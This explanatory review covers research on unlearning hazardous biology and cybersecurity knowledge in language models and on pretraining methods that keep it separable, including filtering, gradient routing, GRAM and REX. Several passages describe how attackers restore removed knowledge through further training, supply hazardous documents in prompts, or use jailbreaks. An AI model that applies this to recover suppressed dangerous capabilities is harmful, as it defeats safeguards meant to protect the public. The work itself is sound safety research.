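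The WMDP forget sets don't closely match the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Removing only what the cybersecurity texts teach might therefore leave the model able to answer many of the questions. To reduce the model to guessing, a method has to make it forget things that aren't in the forget set, and the same kind of spread damages neighbouring subjects.

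### Measuring damage by distance

A single retain score cannot show how far the damage spreads. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it as a function of distance from the removed topic:

ripple(*x*) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance *x*

If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% on close topics and from 70% to 68% on distant ones, the ripple is 30 points for the close topics and 2 points for the distant ones.

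To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to assign each WMDP biology question to a topic, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 nearest English Wikipedia articles by text-embedding similarity and generated five questions from each article. After removing duplicates, they had 352,961 questions. When human participants compared an article close to the topic with one far from it, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time.

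All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct did the most damage to knowledge closest to the target. With most methods, accuracy recovered as distance from the target increased, but at different rates. It recovered smoothly with ELM, while TAR and gradient difference caused large losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same unlearned models with MMLU had reported minimal loss.

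The damage also depended on when training stopped. Accuracy fell steadily during RMU training, but during ELM training it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

The curves for ELM were almost identical in four models from different families, and the curves for RMU were almost identical in two. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern of damage depends mainly on the method. Their data fit that conclusion, but all four models had ordinary training and may have stored biology in similarly entangled ways. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model that stores its knowledge more separately would be damaged less.

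Accuracy also fell much more on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics, a finding that is harder to interpret. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings and leaves the underlying concept largely intact. This may be partly right, but RMU trains on research papers, not on the test questions. The new questions also come from encyclopedia articles, which contain many harmless facts about dangerous topics, and a good method should preserve those facts.

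Distance between texts is only a rough guide to which facts depend on each other. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the nearest article was about an album of the same name, and the colour orange came soon after. The distance also comes from a separate embedding model, so it does not measure how the unlearned model represents the topics.

#### Gaps that averages hide

Damage can also vary a lot among topics at the same distance. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained without the forget set, which are the usual standard for successful unlearning. The two could look similar on average but make sharply different predictions on particular retained images.

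*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searches for such cases in language models. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. It searches for holes first among questions close to the forget set, then among questions further away. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images, where a hole may appear only for particular combinations of image and question.

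This kind of search is good at finding failures that a fixed test would miss. It cannot measure how common those failures are, because it looks for questions the model answers badly. A developer would need both this kind of search and a broad test such as RippleBench.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

These results show that damage is worst near the removed topic, but nearby topics differ from distant ones in more ways than how a model stores them. To test whether entanglement itself matters, researchers have to vary it and measure how unlearning changes.

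Zhao and colleagues made an early attempt with image classifiers, using the forget sets with low, medium and high Variance Entanglement Scores (VES) described earlier. They scored each unlearning method by how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forget set:

score = (1 − *d*_forget) × (1 − *d*_retain) × (1 − *d*_test)

Each *d* is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on one set of images. Differences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81, and a perfect match gives 1.

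Every method scored worse on highly entangled forget sets than on less entangled ones. The worst-performing methods train the model to mislabel the forget images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forget image and a retained image have similar embeddings, teaching the model a wrong label for the forget image also teaches it that label for the retained one.

Zhao and colleagues varied entanglement by changing which images the model had to forget. They ranked all the training images by the distance of their embeddings from the overall average, and took each forget set from a different part of the ranking. The sets could therefore also differ in how typical their images were, which classes they came from and how strongly the model had memorised them. In a separate experiment, they found that memorised images are harder to unlearn. Their comparison shows that VES can help identify difficult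 forget sets, but not that entanglement causes the difficulty.

#### Changing the model and keeping the data fixed

Wybitul and colleagues removed this confound in 2026 by using the same data and unlearning methods on models that differed in how separately they stored biology. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia using selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small set of weights. They applied the masking for a different share of the training steps in each model, from 0% to 100%. By VES and the two other measures of distance between domains, biology became more separate as this share rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a more separate one.

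The forget set contained all articles classified as biology, about 3.7% of the training text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed an adjacent set, which the unlearning methods never trained on. The remaining articles were the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues applied three methods to every model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** raises the loss on biology text, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set.
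- **Weight divergence regularisation** trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- **RMU** works as described above.

More aggressive unlearning does more damage, so a fair comparison needs equal forgetting. The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more the retain and adjacent losses rose in the most entangled model than in the most separated ones:

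| Method | Cost to retain set | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times higher, within overlapping standard errors | Same order of models, within overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times higher, with one model out of order | No clear order |

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral damage. The effect for weight divergence regularisation may be smaller because that method pushes all the weights away from their original values and never trains on biology text, so it cannot benefit much from the separation.

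The result is weaker for adjacent subjects, which matter most for dangerous knowledge. Training had separated biology from these subjects only about two thirds as much as from the retain set. With RMU, the damage to adjacent subjects was so small that Wybitul and colleagues say they could not detect an order, though there may have been one.

They also acknowledge that their training method may have changed other properties of the models. For example, confining biology to a small set of weights changes where the model stores it as well as how much it shares with other subjects, and either change could make unlearning easier. They repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but report only one trained model at each level of separation, so the standard errors don't include chance variation from the original training.

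The choice of method may matter more than separation. Retain loss rose about a hundredth as much with RMU as with weight divergence regularisation, whereas separating biology reduced the rise by a factor of 4 at most. The experiment removed all of biology from small models. Separating dangerous biology from the rest could be much harder.

### When a single step must cause damage

Before changing any weights, a developer can also ask whether the next training step can remove knowledge without harming what the model should keep. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) derived an exact condition for when a small step can do this.

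Let *g_f* be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. Let *g_r* be the same for the retain set. A small change in the weights, Δ*w*, changes the forget loss by about *g_f* · Δ*w* and the retain loss by about *g_r* · Δ*w*. The developer wants to raise the forget loss by at least *Q* without raising the retain loss, using a step no longer than *R*.

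If the two gradients are at an angle *θ* of 90° or more, a step along *g_f* doesn't raise the retain loss. If the angle is smaller, the step has to leave out the part of *g_f* that lies along *g_r*. The remaining part has length |*g_f*| sin *θ*, so the forget loss can rise by at most *R*|*g_f*| sin *θ* without damage. Damage is unavoidable exactly when *Q* is larger than this. Chen and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the dot product:

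*g_r* · *g_f* > √(|*g_r*|²|*g_f*|² − *Q*²|*g_r*|²/*R*²)

If the gradients on the two datasets have a cosine of 0.6, sin *θ* is 0.8, and a harmless step can still remove knowledge at 80% of the maximum rate. At a cosine of 0.99, this falls to 14%. If the two datasets are identical, removing any knowledge does damage.

The damage is "unavoidable" only for a single step at a chosen rate of forgetting. A slower rate would avoid it unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. But this may not work for long, because in Chen and colleagues' image experiments the dot product rose as unlearning went on. They use the condition to decide when to stop.

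The condition also protects only the average retain loss. Suppose that virology makes up 1% of the retain set. A fall of about 0.01 in the loss on everything else would cancel a rise of 1 in the virology loss, and the condition would not detect the damage. To protect virology separately, a developer would have to give it its own gradient and constraint.

Chen and colleagues tested the dot product by mixing different shares of similar images into the forget and retain sets of an image classifier. The dot product correlated with the share at about 0.99, and as the share rose, unlearning became harder for their own method and the others they tried. In Llama-2-7B, the average dot product was 0.00061 when the retain set included paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it did not. Both tests changed the data, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The results support the dot product as a measure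 of unlearning difficulty, but they don't distinguish similar content from shared storage.

### Which linked facts survive

Entanglement may also affect how well a method removes the facts it targets. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using facts about the Harry Potter novels and US senators in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

They drew a graph for each subject, linking people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. Each question received a score based on the entities it mentions:

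score = sum over entities of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

"Steps" is the number of links between the entity and the nearest of a few central entities. A central character mentioned once contributes 1, and a character two links away contributes 0.72. The score measures statistical association in text, which Shah and colleagues use as a stand-in for how closely the model links the facts.

They applied two unlearning methods. One, known as WHP, trains the model to replace specific answers with generic text. The other, GA+KL, raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent and penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. The table shows the correlation between a question's score and how often the model recalled the fact:

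| Model | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often. WHP weakened this correlation, while GA+KL reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject. If GA+KL had suppressed every fact equally, the correlation would have moved towards zero without changing sign.

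Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. A simpler explanation is that the forget set mentions well-connected entities more often, which gives the method more chances to remove them. The negative correlations are also weak and account for at most about 6% of the variation in recall.

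The reversal still shows that the same entanglement score can predict opposite outcomes for two methods. A developer using WHP should check the best-connected facts most carefully for incomplete removal, while one using GA+KL should check the isolated ones. Shah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a question's outcome before unlearning, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. If their explanation is right, gradient ascent could also damage harmless facts that share the same weights, but the correlations cover only the facts the developer wanted to remove.

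### Loss that comes from the content

A better removal method, or a model that stores dangerous and nearby knowledge more separately, can reduce the damage that comes from shared storage, but neither can help when the dangerous facts follow from facts the developer wants to keep.

Suppose a model knows that Ann is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carl. If a developer deletes the fact that Ann is older than Carl, the model can still work it out from the other two. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of those two facts or the model's ability to reason about age. This is true even if the model stores the three facts in completely separate directions. Similarly, the limits on erasing one of two associated concepts depend on the data, not on the erasure method.

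Rinberg and colleagues distinguish this unavoidable spillover from incidental spillover. For example, a method may suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same texts, even if their work is unrelated.

Comparing methods at equal forgetting can partly separate avoidable damage from unavoidable damage. If two methods remove the same knowledge from the same model and one damages virology less, the difference was avoidable. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using facts about invented authors. Its method applies stronger unlearning to examples close to retained knowledge, and penalises forgetting beyond what would be expected from a model that had never seen the data. In one setting, this raised a score for how closely the model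 matched a retrained one from 0.09 to 0.79, with no loss of general usefulness. The damage that remains after a developer has tried many methods is an upper limit on the unavoidable part, because a better method may still exist.

Very low damage can also be misleading. Li and colleagues scored WMDP by taking the most probable of the four answer letters, so the model couldn't reason before answering. A model that kept all the harmless facts and could work out the dangerous ones step by step might still score close to the 25% expected from guessing. If removing dual-use knowledge causes no damage to neighbouring subjects, that is a reason to test whether the model can rebuild what it lost.

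How much loss is unavoidable depends on the subject. Li and colleagues think developers could remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes with little effect on what a model knows about general biology or developing countermeasures. Most knowledge of cybersecurity is useful for both attack and defence. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

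They propose offering two versions of a model to handle knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The public would use the unlearned version, while approved users such as virologists and security professionals could use the original. Those specialists would keep the knowledge they need, but students and others without approval would lose it.

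## Training models so that dangerous knowledge can be separated

Unlearning has to remove knowledge that ordinary training has already spread through a model's weights. A developer who controls the training can instead confine the dangerous knowledge to chosen weights and delete those weights afterwards, or leave the dangerous material out of the training data.

### Reserving weights for one subject

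In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and every weight then moves slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to block some of these updates depending on the text, so that the developer controls which weights learn from which text. Their procedure for removing a subject has three steps:

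1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the unwanted texts, reduce or block the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters, reserving 80 existing neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone damaged the whole model. Brief training on web text repaired most of this damage. They then trained the model on two of the biology papers to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss on such papers stayed 0.18 above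 its original value, so the probability of the correct token was about 17% lower. On web text, the loss was only 0.03 above the original.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later reused to vary entanglement. It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer and treats three groups of text differently. When biology is the subject to remove, the groups are:

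| Training text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

The training in the first row keeps biology knowledge out of the other weights. The training in the second row gets the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them at the end does little damage to its performance on other subjects.

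The 2024 version blocked the error signal as it passed through a layer's activations. This also distorted the updates to earlier layers, and some weights outside the reserved region could still learn from the unwanted text. For that text, selective gradient masking computes all the updates normally, then discards those for weights outside the reserved region. In tests on small models, it removed more of the unwanted knowledge and kept more of the rest.

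### Why unlabelled text also settles in the reserved weights

Developers can't label every dangerous text, but gradient routing can still work because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text builds features for the subject in the reserved weights. When the model then trains on related unlabelled text, those features help it predict the text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so less knowledge of the subject ends up in them.

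For example, suppose a model must learn to output 1 on biology text, and its output is the sum of contributions from the reserved weights and the other weights. Training on labelled text has already raised the reserved contribution to 0.9, so the remaining error on unlabelled biology text is 0.1. If both contributions grow equally fast, each rises by 0.05. Deleting the reserved weights then removes 0.95 and leaves an output of 0.05. If the developer had instead dropped the labelled text from the training data, training on the unlabelled text could eventually have raised the other weights' contribution to 1.

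Cloud and colleagues found that absorption extended well beyond the labels. In a language model, they routed only the predictions of the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations. After training, that coordinate also aligned with the output vectors for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and increasing its value steered the model towards writing about California.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and compared each resulting model with ordinary models trained on different amounts of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leak was therefore equivalent to about 0.7% of the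 unlabelled text, compared with 100%, by definition, for a filter that missed the same stories.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Dangerous and ordinary virology share most of their vocabulary, so absorption could also draw harmless material into the reserved weights.

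### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The more realistic test used the Wikipedia text and the 254-million-parameter design that Wybitul and colleagues later adopted. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. They assigned a random 10% of the other articles to the category in the second row of the table above and treated the rest as unlabelled.

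The study compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. All models had the same compute budget, so the filtered models trained for longer on the remaining subjects.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into compute. In ordinary training, loss falls with compute *C* roughly as *αC*^(−*β*), where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to models of several sizes. If *β* is 0.1, a loss 1% above the baseline corresponds to 1.01^(−10), or about 91%, of the baseline's compute. The compute penalty is then 9%. The table gives the penalties after removal. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the baseline:

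| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology, and during training it had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on neighbouring science. By the end of training, however, the weak filter had removed nearly as much biology with less than a fifth of the penalty on neighbouring science, and it had not slowed progress on general knowledge. Part of the 38% penalty reflects biology in medical articles, which the method was supposed to remove. The rest may be harmless science that the reserved weights absorbed, but the loss figures don't show how much each contributes.

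Masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model needed seven times as much biology text to return to the baseline as a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. Some of the removal may still have been shallow, because the masked model at first relearned faster than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, although both took about as long to recover fully.

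### Never teaching the material

Filtering is simpler, and researchers have tested it on much larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to list key terms from papers on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. Their strong filter removed all of these documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. In the final stage of training, they used a milder filter that ran these documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

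The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods could withstand.

Related subjects are more at risk, as they are in unlearning. Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier from this project caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Much of the harmless material that such a filter removes is probably ordinary biology and medicine.

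A narrower filter may preserve more useful training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gave a better trade-off between the capabilities the model lost and those it kept. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, and the method worked even with imperfect labels. The paper still calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because its classifier recognises text on a related subject, while the ideal filter would remove only the tokens that make a model more capable of causing harm.

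Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Methods that scramble activations on harmful text helped against this, but no defence tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness.

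#### What developers report using

Leading developers say they filter their training data, but they publish few details. Shilov and colleagues cite 2025 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as evidence that the practice is spreading. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model, which describes filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

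In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. The models' accuracy above random guessing fell by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, while their useful capabilities remained. On a four-choice test, this would lower a score of 65% to about 52%, so the filtered models still had much of the harmful knowledge. Unlearning often brings such scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the knowledge it suppresses is much easier to restore than knowledge filtered out before training.

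### Making harmful requests easier to separate

Concept concentration (COCA) trains a model to represent harmful requests in a way that makes linear erasure more effective, whereas masking and filtering control what the model knows. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a linear setting, an intervention can erase harmful concepts without reducing a model's usefulness, but that this is not possible in general when the boundary between harmful and harmless is nonlinear.

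Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 for promoting something and −1 for preventing it, and another is 1 for disease and −1 for health. Promoting disease (1, 1) and preventing health (−1, −1) are harmful, while preventing disease (−1, 1) and promoting health (1, −1) are harmless. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so linear erasure removes nothing. Deleting the first coordinate would remove the information about which requests are harmful, but the model could no longer distinguish preventing a disease from promoting one.

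COCA rewrites the training examples so that the model first identifies any potentially unsafe concepts in the request, then reasons about how to answer before responding. This simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless representations. In the example, the reasoning might add a third coordinate that is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A linear method could easily find and change this coordinate.

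Yang and colleagues tested COCA with several intervention methods and model architectures. COCA significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), including kinds unlike those in the training data. The models kept their strong performance on mathematics and code.

Mathematics and code are far from the harmful material, so performance on them is weak evidence of whether the model's abilities in medicine or security research were damaged. The reasoning could also reduce jailbreaks even without cleaner representations. In the example, a later layer can still work out which requests are harmful from the first two coordinates alone. COCA therefore makes harmful content easier to find and change, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights.

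### Do the results hold in larger models?

Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept because their models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

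In GRAM, every layer has a large core that is always on and a small module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both run, but the module learns from every batch and the core from only some. On general text, the model sometimes trains with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the core performs well with or without it. To remove a subject, the developer switches off its module.

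The main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off GRAM's modules had nearly the same effect as training separate models on filtered data, and GRAM needed a fifth of the training compute. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subjects but not on the others, and GRAM's results closely matched theirs. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects.

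GRAM also separated knowledge much better than filtering when some labels were missing. With labels on only half of the training data, filtered models did as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. However, a model with 60% of the usual training in virology would still have substantial knowledge of the subject.

The evidence at the largest sizes is thin, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion did not fit the trend. They also measured prediction loss, not performance on practical tasks, and did not test whether later training to follow instructions would undo the separation. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but the company has not tested it at the scale of its leading models or used it in any version of Claude.

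#### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

Masking and GRAM require training a model from scratch, which is expensive. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to trained models with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX has four steps:

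1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add copies of them to the model, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts.
3. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
4. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to remove what is left.

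Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Deleting the copies from this model lowered its hazardous biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed its general knowledge score by less than 3 points. After the final step, its hazardous biology score was 32.4%, not far above chance.

After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, the score rose to 42.8%. With the best of nine unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. However, REX's procedure reattaches the copies during this training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them again at the end. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when that person trains it further.

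The need for RMU at the end also shows that moving knowledge is harder than controlling where it goes from the start. REX leaves the attention layers and embeddings unchanged while moving knowledge, so any hazardous knowledge in them stays there.

### The cost of learning subjects separately

Training on one subject can improve a model's performance on others, and separation can remove some of that benefit. In the Wikipedia experiment, the weak filter made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, although the model had spent more of its training on those subjects than the baseline had. The removed biology articles would evidently have helped the model learn those subjects.

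Masking also weakens the full model's knowledge of biology, which matters if a developer wants to keep that version for approved users. Before deletion, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because biology articles could update only a small part of it. Shilov and colleagues then reserved four times as many neurons and let biology articles also update the embeddings and some of the shared weights in each layer. This reduced the penalty to 30%, with almost no loss of performance on other subjects. But the extra sharing also left more biology in the public version, whose penalty after deletion fell from 99% to 88%.

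GRAM seems to manage this trade-off better because its core learns from some of the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues think training on all the subjects together helped GRAM with the ones it kept, whereas each filtered model was trained on only one. But whatever the core learns from virology papers stays in the model when the virology module is off.

### Facts that belong on both sides

The labels on harmless text matter as much as those on dangerous text, because labels apply to whole texts and the same fact can appear in both kinds. Suppose that a paper on enhancing viruses and a paper on vaccines both explain how a virus enters a cell. Masking stores the fact from the first paper in the reserved weights. If the developer labels the vaccine paper as harmless, the model trains on it with those weights off and has to learn the fact again in the remaining weights, so deleting the reserved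 weights leaves a copy. If the vaccine paper has no label, the reserved weights may absorb the fact, and deleting them may take it away from vaccine researchers too.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that some of this damage may be unavoidable. They hope gradient routing can reduce it by isolating a narrower set of capabilities than a filter could, but their virology test did not measure the effect on the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

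A single GRAM training run can supply 16 versions of a model, rather than just one public and one restricted version, because each of its four modules covers one subject and can be turned on or off separately. A hospital could receive a version with virology but without cybersecurity. In the tests, virology performance stayed about the same when the other modules were also on. Each module still contains both the harmless and the dangerous parts of its subject, so a user who needs ordinary virology must also be trusted with the dangerous parts. A developer could try to train a separate module for the dangerous part, but Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.
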